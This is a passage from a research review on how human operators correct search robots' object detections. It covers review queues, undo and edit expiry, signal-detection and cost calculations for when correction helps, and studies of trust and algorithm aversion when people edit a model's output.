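Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle sits still, and that an amber border reassures them that the vehicle's software has detected the delay. Longer stops did produce more interventions (correlation 0.83). However, participants had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so a border that failed to change may have looked like a fault. A comparison with people who had never seen the alert could help separate these explanations.

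The text messages affected people more than the colours. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and refrained 94% of the time when it didn't. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants couldn't see the passengers' progress, and some suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

This deference saves effort if the vehicle's assessment is right. But a robot that is confident in a false detection sends no request, so an operator who usually waits to be asked will probably leave the coat on the map. Designers should avoid showing such detections in a reassuring colour. A neutral "unreviewed" mark would at least show the operator that nobody has checked them.

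### Required and optional review

Researchers have tested input methods and alerts, but advice on review queues, undo and how long an edit should last comes mostly from working systems and from reasoning about them.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* describes Team CSIRO Data61's required review, in which the operator worked through a list and checked that each object's image and map position were consistent. For example, a good picture of a backpack would not be enough if the marker lay inside solid rock.

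Required review suits irreversible decisions, but it can create a backlog. If robots send two reports a minute and the operator can handle one and a half, 30 reports will be waiting after an hour. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes that robots learn when to join the queue for the operator's attention and when to carry on alone. For perception, carrying on alone means acting on an unchecked detection. That may be acceptable for a detour around a possible obstacle, but a team should still require review before sending medics into an unstable building.

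Batching saves time because the operator switches tasks less often. If each switch to reviewing takes ten seconds and each report takes five, twenty separate reviews take 300 seconds, while four batches of five take 140. But if reports arrive every 30 seconds, the first report in each batch waits two minutes for the fifth. Reports of possible casualties should therefore skip the batch, while reports of bags and other belongings can wait.

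The software can also group repeated sightings of one object so that one decision covers them all. A "reject all" button for everything on the screen would be much riskier, because something that looks like a coat might be a person.

### Undo, and knowing that an edit worked

Designers can protect against wrong edits by asking the operator to confirm edits first or by making them easy to undo. The experts who tried the tablet interface for vehicles complained that it had too many confirmation buttons and that one command was cumbersome to cancel. For edits that are easy to reverse, such as a new label, it is better to apply the edit at once and keep an undo button beside it. If a mistake could cause a collision, the extra step is worthwhile, as with the separate planning and driving modes of perception modification.

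*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* illustrates the value of recovery with a calculation. If a task fails 5% of the time and recovery also fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.25%. But this assumes that somebody notices every error. If operators notice only half of their wrong edits, the rate is 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 2.6%. Listing recent edits with their images would give operators a better chance of noticing mistakes.

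Undo should work on individual items. Suppose an operator relabels a casualty as a coat, moves three other markers and then sees an arm in the sleeve. An ordinary undo button would reverse the three moves first. The operator needs to restore the casualty label, and any task the software cancelled because of the wrong label, without reversing those moves. Undo cannot recover the time a medic has lost, so the software should also list the people and robots that have acted on the edit.

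The operator also has to know whether an edit has taken effect. In Hector UI, the display for a robot's action turns green if it succeeded, orange if someone cancelled it and red if it failed. Success needs to be defined more carefully for a perception edit, because the robot may receive a new label before its planner has used it. An interface could show "sent", then "stored", and then "in use" only after the planner has calculated a route with the new label. If the radio link drops, the operator can then see that the robot is still acting on the old label.

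This status belongs next to the edited object. Several experts who tried the tablet interface said the video took up so much of their attention that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

### How long an edit should last

The lock in the toy-sorting system lasts until the operator removes it. This suits toys that stay where people put them, but a casualty's locked position would become wrong if the person crawled away. The software could lock only the label "person" and let new sightings update the position. It could also lock the label "clothing" on the coat for the whole mission, because that label will stay correct.

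If an operator deletes an obstacle and the deletion later expires, the robot only stops unnecessarily. But if the operator has marked a real hole that the robot can't detect, the robot may drive into it once that edit expires. Edits that make a robot less cautious should therefore expire unless the operator renews them, while edits that make it more cautious should last until someone removes them.

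A fixed time limit is often a poor way to decide when an edit should expire. A 30-second deletion may run out while the robot is waiting for another robot to pass, or still be active when somebody walks into the cleared area. The software could instead end the deletion when the robot has passed the spot or when its sensors pick up something new there. The interface should show this condition beside the edit and alert the operator when the deletion ends, so that a returning obstacle doesn't look like a new one.

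## When does human correction make detection more accurate?

An operator who edits a robot's detections corrects some errors and introduces others. For example, the operator may rightly delete a coat that the robot has labelled as a casualty, but may also delete a real casualty by mistake. Whether the edits help on balance depends on the operator's skill, the detector's quality, how common the targets are and how serious each error is. Most of the evidence comes from calculations for farm robots and from studies of people reviewing images or recordings.

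### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory sorts each decision about an object into one of four outcomes. A hit is a target that the detector reports, and a miss is a target that it does not report. A false positive, or false alarm, is a non-target that it reports, and a correct rejection is a non-target that it does not report. The hit rate is the share of targets reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets reported.

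From these two rates the theory calculates *sensitivity*, or how well the detector tells targets from everything else, and the *response criterion*, or how much evidence it needs before it reports something:

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A detector with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a *d*′ of 1.04 + 1.28 = 2.32. In this model, changing the threshold changes only the criterion. If an engineer lowers the threshold until the detector finds 95% of targets, *d*′ stays at 2.32 and the false-alarm rate rises to 25%. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the team has to make the system more sensitive, and an operator's corrections are one way to do that.

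A second piece of software is another way. Yang and Hostens (2026), in *OpenVeil*, describe a tool that hides people in farm videos before researchers publish them. One detector proposes boxes that might hold a person, and a second network then judges each box. They tested it on 731 frames containing 172 people:

| Setting | People covered | Frames with a false box |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, threshold 0.05 | 172 | 100% |
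| Detector alone, threshold 0.2 | 138 | 42.3% |
| Detector alone, threshold 0.3 | 128 | 14.8% |
| Detector alone, threshold 0.4 | 88 | 3.7% |
| Threshold 0.05, plus the second network | 172 | 3.3% |

The first four rows show the effect of moving the threshold, and the last shows the effect of better sensitivity. The comparison is somewhat biased in the tool's favor, because a researcher drew the reference boxes while checking the tool's proposals. Still, the second network does the same job as an operator who deletes false positives, so a designer should compare the operator with such a network as well as with the detector alone.

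### Four ways to divide the work

Avital Bechar, Joachim Meyer and Yael Edan worked out when a person should help a robot recognise targets, such as melons that it has to pick. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare four levels of collaboration:

| Level | What the robot does | What the operator does | A detection the operator skips |
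|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Finds and marks every target | Does not arise |
| Suggestions | Proposes targets | Accepts the right ones and marks those it missed | Does not count |
| Editing | Marks targets | Deletes false positives and adds misses | Counts as a target |
| Autonomous | Marks targets | Nothing | Counts as a target |

Suggestions and editing can give identical results if the operator checks everything, but they take different amounts of work. Suppose a search area holds 100 targets and 900 other objects. The detector from the earlier example finds 85 targets and raises 90 false alarms, so the operator has 175 boxes to judge. The operator recognises 80% of the false alarms but mistakes 5% of the hits for false alarms.

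The operator accepts about 99 boxes with suggestions (81 right and 18 wrong) and deletes about 76 with editing. If only ten of the thousand objects were targets, at the same rates the operator would accept 28 boxes with suggestions or delete 80 with editing. Suggestions therefore save work when most detections are false. They are riskier if the operator is likely to run out of time, because a real casualty in an unread suggestion would not appear on the map.

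The operator in the example also looks for targets that the detector missed, and finds 40% of them. The totals are:

| | Detector alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 85 | 85 − 4.25 + 6 = 86.75 |
| Targets missed | 15 | 13.25 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Share of reports that are right | 49% | 83% |

The operator has removed 72 false alarms but made a net gain of fewer than two targets, because most of the six newly found targets only replace ones that the operator wrongly deleted. The corrections therefore greatly increase the share of reports that are correct but barely increase the number of casualties found.

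### Putting a value on errors and time

Bechar and colleagues decide between the levels with an objective function, a formula that reduces the performance of the whole system to one number:

*V* = *V*(hits) + *V*(misses) + *V*(false alarms) + *V*(correct rejections) + *V*(time and actions)

For *N* objects, of which a share *p* are targets, let *h* and *f* be the hit and false-alarm rates after any corrections. Each *v* is the value of one outcome, and it is negative for a cost:

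| Term | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Hits | *N* × *p* × *h* × *v*(hit) |
| Misses | *N* × *p* × (1 − *h*) × *v*(miss) |
| False alarms | *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × *v*(false alarm) |
| Correct rejections | *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *v*(correct rejection) |
| Time and actions | time × *v*(unit of time) + actions × *v*(one action) |

The time includes the robot's processing and the operator's work confirming hits, finding further targets and dealing with false alarms, including any the operator creates.

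Bechar and colleagues calculated this number for a range of cases, and the manual level was never the best. The autonomous level was best when the robot's sensitivity was higher than the person's. An earlier paper, *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems* (Bechar, Edan and Meyer, 2006), adds to this result the condition that the whole system's sensitivity never falls below the robot's. So the robot should work alone even in cases where the operator does not make detection worse, presumably because the operator's time costs more than the improvement is worth.

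The 2006 paper also states that collaboration will "always" improve on the best performance of a person alone, whereas the 2009 paper says it will do so "in general". Both results come from numerical analysis and depend on the assumed costs and error rates.

The group's experiments with people are older. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000) found that adding an operator cut detection time by 20% and the number of operations by 40%. *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots* (2003) used images taken in the field and again found that collaboration increased detection and saved time. Detectors of that period had plenty of room for improvement. The 2003 article describes target recognition in harvesting robots as having low detection rates and high false-alarm rates, and Globes (2003) reported that a melon harvester developed with Edan's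 university correctly identified ripe melons 85% of the time in field tests. These older figures are a poor guide to how much a person would add to a current detector.

In *Performance analysis of a human–robot collaborative target recognition system*, Oren and colleagues (2011) examined the costs more closely and found that the operator's decision time strongly affects performance. They also found that tasks fall into two types, those where the system should mainly avoid false alarms and those where it should mainly avoid missing targets.

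They also found that a ratio between differences in the values simplifies the analysis. Signal detection theory suggests why. The best policy is to report an object if the evidence for a target, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*v*(correct rejection) − *v*(false alarm)] / [*v*(hit) − *v*(miss)]

If one object in ten is a target and a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator should keep a box only if the evidence favours a target by at least 9 × 1/5, or 1.8 to 1. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, 0.45 to 1 is enough, so the operator should keep a box even if it looks somewhat more like a coat than a person.

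### When correction stops paying

Judging whether the correction was worthwhile requires values for errors and the operator's time. Suppose we subtract 1 point for each false alarm, 5 for each miss and 2 for each minute of the operator's time, and give no points for hits or correct rejections. The operator takes five seconds to judge each box and 20 minutes to search the images for missed targets.

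Deleting removes 72 false alarms and loses 4.25 targets, for a gain of 72 − 21.25 = 50.75 points. Checking 175 boxes takes 14.6 minutes and costs 29 points, which leaves a net gain of about 22. Adding finds six targets worth 30 points, but the search costs 40, for a net loss of 10. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Case | Net value of deleting | Net value of adding |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | +22 | −10 |
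| 10 targets in 1,000 objects | +59 | −37 |
| 500 targets in 1,000 objects | −145 | +110 |
| Less skilled operator (removes 60% of false alarms, deletes 15% of hits, finds 10% of misses) | −39 | −33 |
| Ten seconds per box | −8 | −10 |
| A miss costs 20 points | −42 | +80 |

Deleting is most useful when targets are rare, because nearly all the boxes are false. With these values, it stops being worthwhile once about 15% of the objects are targets, or if reviewing each box takes more than 8.7 seconds. Adding is more useful when targets are common, because searching takes the same 20 minutes regardless of how many there are to find. It becomes worthwhile once about 13% of the objects are targets.

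The last row is the most relevant to a rescue. If a missed casualty is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this operator should not delete anything, even though the review would keep 95% of the casualties the robot detected. The operator would do better to look for people the robot missed. This calculation slightly overstates the value of adding targets, because it assumes that the operator never marks a false one. If the operator also marked 1% of the 810 objects that the detector had correctly rejected, adding would be worth eight points less.

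Real searches are often closer to the row with ten targets, or worse. Venkat and Anjali cite a police search over forest in which fewer than 3.5% of the detections by anomaly-detection software were correct, or at least 27 false alarms for every correct detection. One of the detectors that Kim and colleagues tested produced about 21 false detections of people per image in forest scenes with nobody in them. At five seconds per box, an operator would need 29 hours to review 1,000 such images. No team has time to delete that many false detections, though doing so would be valuable in principle. A better threshold or a second network should remove most of them first.

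The value of a correct detection can also differ between organisations that use the same detector. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested software that uses a 2020 version of YOLO to look for manure on winter fields in satellite images. Reports of its detections went to Wisconsin's environmental regulator and to a campaign group, which confirmed similar shares of them. But 82% of the spreading that the regulator confirmed fell outside the rules it enforces, so those detections were of little use to it. The campaign group valued them as evidence of pollution.

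A false alarm in that trial could send somebody on a needless drive across the county, and the campaign group's volunteers spent 175 hours visiting sites. The regulator's central office therefore checked each image before sending anyone out and removed obvious mistakes, such as buildings and vegetation. A higher share of the detections that passed this check were confirmed. However, Rothbacher and colleagues counted every detection that the staff removed as false, so the check could only raise that share. Nobody visited the rejected sites, so the number of real cases the staff threw out is unknown. The same problem would affect any search where a team follows up only on the detections that its operator keeps.

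### Switching levels during a mission

The best level can change within an hour, for example when the light fades or the operator tires. Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011), in *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System*, developed a controller that chooses the level while the system is running. It compares the objective function at the current level with its value at the best level and takes account of the disruption:

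value of switching = [*V*(best) − *V*(current)] + response time × *v*(time) + earliness × *v*(early switch)

Both added values are negative. *Earliness* measures how far a switch departs from the normal interval between switches, and its penalty stops the controller from switching back and forth.

Suppose editing is now worth 22 points more than autonomous detection. Switching to it takes five minutes, which deducts 2 points a minute, and switching now would be three steps early, which deducts 5 points a step. The value of switching is 22 − 10 − 15 = −3, so the controller waits. One step later, the switch would be only two steps early, so its value is 22 − 10 − 10 = +2 and the controller calls in the operator.

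Tkach and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each distribution of targets, using human performance figures from a melon-detection experiment. Switching between collaboration levels improved performance, in some cases by more than 90%. They assume that the person does not influence the robot. Their algorithms can also settle on a level that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

A larger obstacle outside a simulation is that the controller needs to know the current error rates, and nobody knows during a search how many casualties the robot has missed. Test images can keep the operator's rates up to date, but the detector's rates in new terrain would remain uncertain. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, the operator instead sets the drone's two confidence thresholds for each area, based on the terrain, existing intelligence and the operator's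 own abilities. This is a cruder way to change how much the operator reviews, but it doesn't require calculating a hit rate during the search.

### What people correct in a modern detector's output

The review of Yang and Hostens's farm videos shows that correcting a detector from this decade can consist mostly of deleting false alarms. One of the two researchers checked 3,194 frames containing 6,362 proposed boxes, removed 1,763 boxes as false alarms, moved 38 and added only 18 new ones. The review took about 2.4 hours, with a median of 0.6 seconds per frame. Deleting boxes took very little time, though the reviewer knew the tool well and could approve a correct frame with one key.

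The small number of additions could mean the software missed almost nobody, as its designers intended when they set a low threshold. It could also mean the reviewer overlooked the same people the software did. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because anyone they both missed would not appear in the reference labels.

Other work suggests that reviewers may overlook a lot. *AegisBench* explains that in aerial search, a frame without detections looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector has failed, so nothing prompts the operator to look again.

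People also leave out many objects when they label images for research. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had annotators search three standard datasets again. The number of labelled objects rose by 5.1% in Cityscapes, 8.6% in Pascal VOC and 60% in KITTI (from 39,597 to 63,348). Part of the increase comes from labelling groups and regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. But where they missed a pedestrian, scoring against their labels counts a correct detection of that pedestrian as a false alarm, and a reviewer's deletion of that detection as a correction.

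The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion of a study. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in recordings of sleep. The professionals first worked alone, then revised their marks after seeing suggestions from a neural network. The researchers scored the results by F1, which is

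2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and is 1 for a perfect result. They used two references, one from a consensus of experts and one from the clinical labels that had trained the network:

| Reference | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Labels used for training | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

When scored against the consensus, participants found more events with the network's suggestions (64 of 76 on average, up from 53) but also raised more false alarms (90, up from 61), and the two effects cancelled out. They added many of the suggestions and rarely deleted a mark of their own. When scored against the training labels, participants improved with help but would have done even better by accepting every suggestion. The consensus probably favours the participants, because the researchers built it partly from their unaided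 marks, while the training labels clearly favour the network. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. When trained people disagree this much about what counts as a target, "more accurate" has no firm meaning. A search for casualties rarely has this problem once somebody reaches the spot.

### When the detector is better than its reviewer

The operator in the worked example finds 40% of missed targets and wrongly deletes 5% of hits. As the detector improves, there are fewer misses to find and more hits to delete. The gains and losses balance when the detector finds about 89% of the targets. If it finds 97 of 100, the operator adds about one and deletes about five, which leaves 93. With only ten false alarms to remove, the correction does harm even with no penalty for the operator's time and a penalty of only five points per miss.

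This assumes that the operator is as good at spotting the remaining false alarms as the earlier ones, and the best recent evidence suggests otherwise. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained people and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. The false pairs were ones that commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match. The researchers grouped them by how strict the software's threshold would have to be to exclude them:

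| Threshold range | False matches that people accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower security | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Medium security | Between the other two | 1.70 |
| Higher security | 21% | 1.24 |

A stricter threshold removes the false matches that people spot easily and leaves those that are hard for people too. Reviewers still caught about 80% of even the hardest group, but they accepted only 67% of the true matches. If such reviewers had the final say on 10,000 true matches and ten false ones, they would reject eight of the false matches and 3,300 of the true ones.

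Accuracy would probably be higher at an actual checkpoint than in the study, where the true pairs were those the software had scored lowest. Nine of the 12 pairs each person saw were also false, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". But participants did not see the software's decision, and seeing it could have made them less likely to catch its mistakes.

The four face-recognition programs had similar accuracy, but the reviewers' *d*′ on the hardest pairs ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on which program had chosen the pairs. A team buying a detector for a search robot could run the same comparison, because the better choice between two equally accurate detectors is the one whose mistakes the team's operators can see.

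A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still have something to add. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person and an AI system that each hold some evidence about a yes-or-no question. The strength of the evidence is *τ*ₕ for the person and *τ*ₐ for the AI, and *λ* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person gives the two sources weights *w*ₕ and *w*ₐ, the chance of a correct decision is

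Φ[ (*w*ₕ*τ*ₕ + *w*ₐ*τ*ₐ) / √(2(*w*ₕ²*τ*ₕ + *w*ₐ²*τ*ₐ + 2*w*ₕ*w*ₐ*τ*ₐ*λ)) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *τ*ₕ = 1, *τ*ₐ = 4 and *λ* = 0.2. The person alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 92.1%. With the best possible weights they reach 92.3% together. In data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with the help of language models from 2024, Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. With that weight, and full weight on the person's own evidence, the pair in the example is right 87.2% of the time. The AI has greatly improved the person, and the person has made the AI's answer worse.

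In the model, a better AI can also lower the pair's accuracy if the person and the AI share much of their evidence and the person counts the shared part twice. But the loss can be very small. If the overlap is 80% and the person gives the AI full weight, improving the AI from 59% to 64% accuracy lowers the pair's accuracy from 75.6% to 75.4%. Ignoring a strong detector lowers accuracy more than this double counting does.

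Kong and colleagues' best case seems to contradict the finding of Bechar and colleagues that a more sensitive robot should work alone. The results differ partly because the newer model leaves out the cost of time, and partly because of how the team combines the robot's and the operator's judgements. With a delete button, the operator alone decides whether to remove a box. Software that treats the operator's judgement as one more piece of evidence, as in Bayesian fusion, can keep a strong detection despite a weak objection.

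Outside detection, combining people with a more accurate AI usually gives worse results than using the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites this finding from a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which also found that the combination beat both when the people were better than the AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to spot lies were right 76% of the time with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time.

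*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes one exception. People checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. Working alone, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With the AI's help, they generally did better than either people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. A legal reviewer can look up the document behind a recommendation, but someone judging whether a statement is a lie has little to check the advice against. An operator who has only the detector's own blurred image is probably closer to the person judging a lie.

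A strong detector can decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to the operator. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. When people saw the model's top two answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose significantly only on the questions the model had answered correctly.

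Sending doubtful cases to a person helps little if the person sees only what the model has already used. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what the person lacks. A search team can also give the operator evidence the detector lacks, such as a thermal image, a second drone's view from another angle or a report from a medic who has walked past the stall.

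## Does correcting a system raise or lower trust in it?

A detector can improve an operator's decisions only if the operator is willing to use it, and people often reject software after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program err tended to prefer a human's forecasts, even if they had seen that the program was more accurate. Letting people correct the program might overcome this reluctance, but each correction might also remind them how often the program is wrong. There is evidence for both effects, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all trust.

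### The appeal of a small edit

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the same predictions, and everyone knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

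In the first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. If they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. The second study tightened the limit, with 816 people online:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
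| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

A change of two can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles. Participants apparently wanted some say in the result, but how much they had made little difference.

The groups who could edit the forecasts also did better, mainly because more of them used the model, and the edits themselves added little. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that was not significant. Those who changed its forecasts as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5.

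Editing also seemed to improve people's opinion of the model. Of those who could edit in the first round, 30% left the second round entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who could not. However, those who could not edit had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't yet learned how badly they would do alone.

The effect also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, the option to make small changes raised the share of people willing to use the model from 46% to 69%, and the share willing to use another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

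Most corrections of a robot's perception, though, are more like overruling a forecast completely than adjusting it slightly. If a robot mistakes a coat for a casualty, for example, the operator deletes the report. In an earlier draft of their paper, Dietvorst and colleagues describe a test of complete overruling, in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. When participants could overrule the model on ten of its 20 forecasts, 77% chose to use it, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. But the first group's forecasts were no more accurate overall, partly because people who overruled the model often moved a long way from its forecasts.

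A robot interface could still limit the effect of an edit by treating it as evidence, as Bayesian fusion does. The forecasting studies suggest that operators might accept such a limit, but the participants in those studies were not correcting a detector.

### Later tests of the effect

The finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions has been replicated at least once. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They could use a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. The share who chose it was 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions and 73.9% when they could shift each one by up to 50 bicycles.

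Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would work as well as letting people adjust it. Of the participants who saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no graphs. The difference was not significant. This result somewhat supports giving robot operators directability as well as observability, but it is weak evidence against explanations in general, because participants saw the graphs only once, before the task, and the graphs didn't explain any particular prediction.

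Other tests have been less encouraging. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised this preference by only 7 percentage points. In the earlier tests, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement.

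Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the original experiment on two online platforms. They "partly" confirmed its result and had trouble reproducing findings. They also gave people control over how the model was built. People became more willing to use the model if they could choose its algorithm, but not if they could change its inputs, according to a workshop version of the study, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*. Correcting a robot's detection changes the software's output, so the original experiment is the closer comparison.

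Algorithm aversion does not always appear. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) reports an experiment with 87 people that found no such aversion immediately after the algorithm had given bad advice. The sample was small, but if a team's operators are willing to use the detector anyway, there is little reluctance for an edit button to reduce.

### Correcting mistakes in plain view

Someone correcting a detector can often see its mistake, whereas people who adjusted a forecast couldn't tell whether it was wrong because they didn't know the student's real score. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied correction of a detector in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. In their online study, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers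 had prepared the boxes by hand and included errors in 18 photographs. About half the errors were false positives and half were misses.

All participants said whether the system had marked each photograph correctly. One group also corrected the system's errors by deleting false boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, although nothing the participants did affected the system. Over the three rounds, some people in each group saw the system's accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and the rest saw it stay at 80%.

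Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". The people who had made corrections reported lower trust. Correcting accounted for 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings, equivalent to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between the groups. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the correcting group would report lower trust than one from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if correcting made no difference. The correcting group also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, with correcting accounting for 3.5% of the variation in those estimates.

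Honeycutt and colleagues expected trust to rise if the system improved after people corrected it. Participants noticed the improvement, but their trust fell by about the same amount whether the system got better or worse.

Their explanation is that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. If it takes two seconds to approve a correct photograph and eight to fix a wrong one, then in a round of 30 photographs with 80% accuracy, a participant spends 48 seconds on the 24 correct ones and 48 seconds on the six errors. Someone who judged the system by the time they spent on each kind would think it got half the photographs wrong.

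The experiment didn't measure what people remembered, so this remains a hypothesis. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that people may have found the corrections a nuisance. The two groups differed in other ways too. Only the correcting group believed the system was learning, and only that group waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated.

### Three more experiments

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tried to separate these differences in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In their first experiment, 107 people did the same face-detection task with a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In half the conditions, participants had to correct the boxes, and in the other half they only said whether the system had got each photograph right. Within each half, some participants believed the system was learning from them and others did not.

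The belief made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their detailed results show no significant effect on trust, and the gap in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, and this result only just reached significance. In contrast, the 2020 results showed an effect on trust and estimated accuracy but none on perceived change.

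The new experiment doesn't overturn the 2020 one, though. With 107 participants, it had about a one-in-three chance of missing an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020. It also isn't an independent replication, because two of its four conditions reuse data from 2020. Together, the two studies make it plausible that correcting obvious errors lowers trust a little, but they don't establish it.

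The other two experiments used text. A classifier labeled textbook passages as history or computer science, again with 80% accuracy, and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. One group of participants gave no feedback. A second group corrected wrong topics and rated the highlighted words, and a third also replaced those words with ones they considered more relevant.

| Experiment | Participants | Material | Effect of correcting on trust | Estimated accuracy over the rounds |
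|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Photographs of faces | Not significant | Fell |
| 2 | 144 | Textbook passages | Not significant | Rose |
| 3 | 94 | The same passages, with the order varied | Not significant | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how much a correction is a matter of opinion. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting the box means fixing a faulty machine's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do.

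The experiments give this idea only limited support. The text system showed reasons for its answers and the face detector did not, which could also explain a difference. The participants who only corrected the topic and rated the words were fixing something with a right answer, and their trust didn't fall significantly either. The clearest contrast in the table is that estimates of accuracy fell in one experiment and rose in the other, but correcting can't have caused this, because every group within each experiment showed the same trend, including people who gave no feedback.

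The distinction may still matter for robots. The object by the stall is either a coat or a casualty, but whether a low branch counts as an obstacle depends partly on how many scratches the team will accept. An operator who marks the branch as passable is telling the robot about the team's priorities, and may feel differently about that than about correcting the robot for the twentieth time that day when it mistakes a coat for a casualty.

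### Willingness, trust and reliance

An operator could choose a robot with editable detections and still rate its detector poorly. The choice takes into account the whole system, including the operator's ability to correct errors, while the rating covers only the detector. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies mainly measured willingness to use a system and tested the effect of allowing people to make changes. Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection studies measured reported trust and perceived accuracy among people who had no choice about using the system, and tested the effect of requiring them to make changes.

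For safety, reliance is more important than any of these. Operators should accept correct reports and change wrong ones, but there is little evidence that an edit control helps them tell the two apart. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so the option to adjust increased use of the recommendations but made decisions worse. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), participants forecast share prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which they could ignore. On average, they relied about equally on a good algorithm and a poor one.

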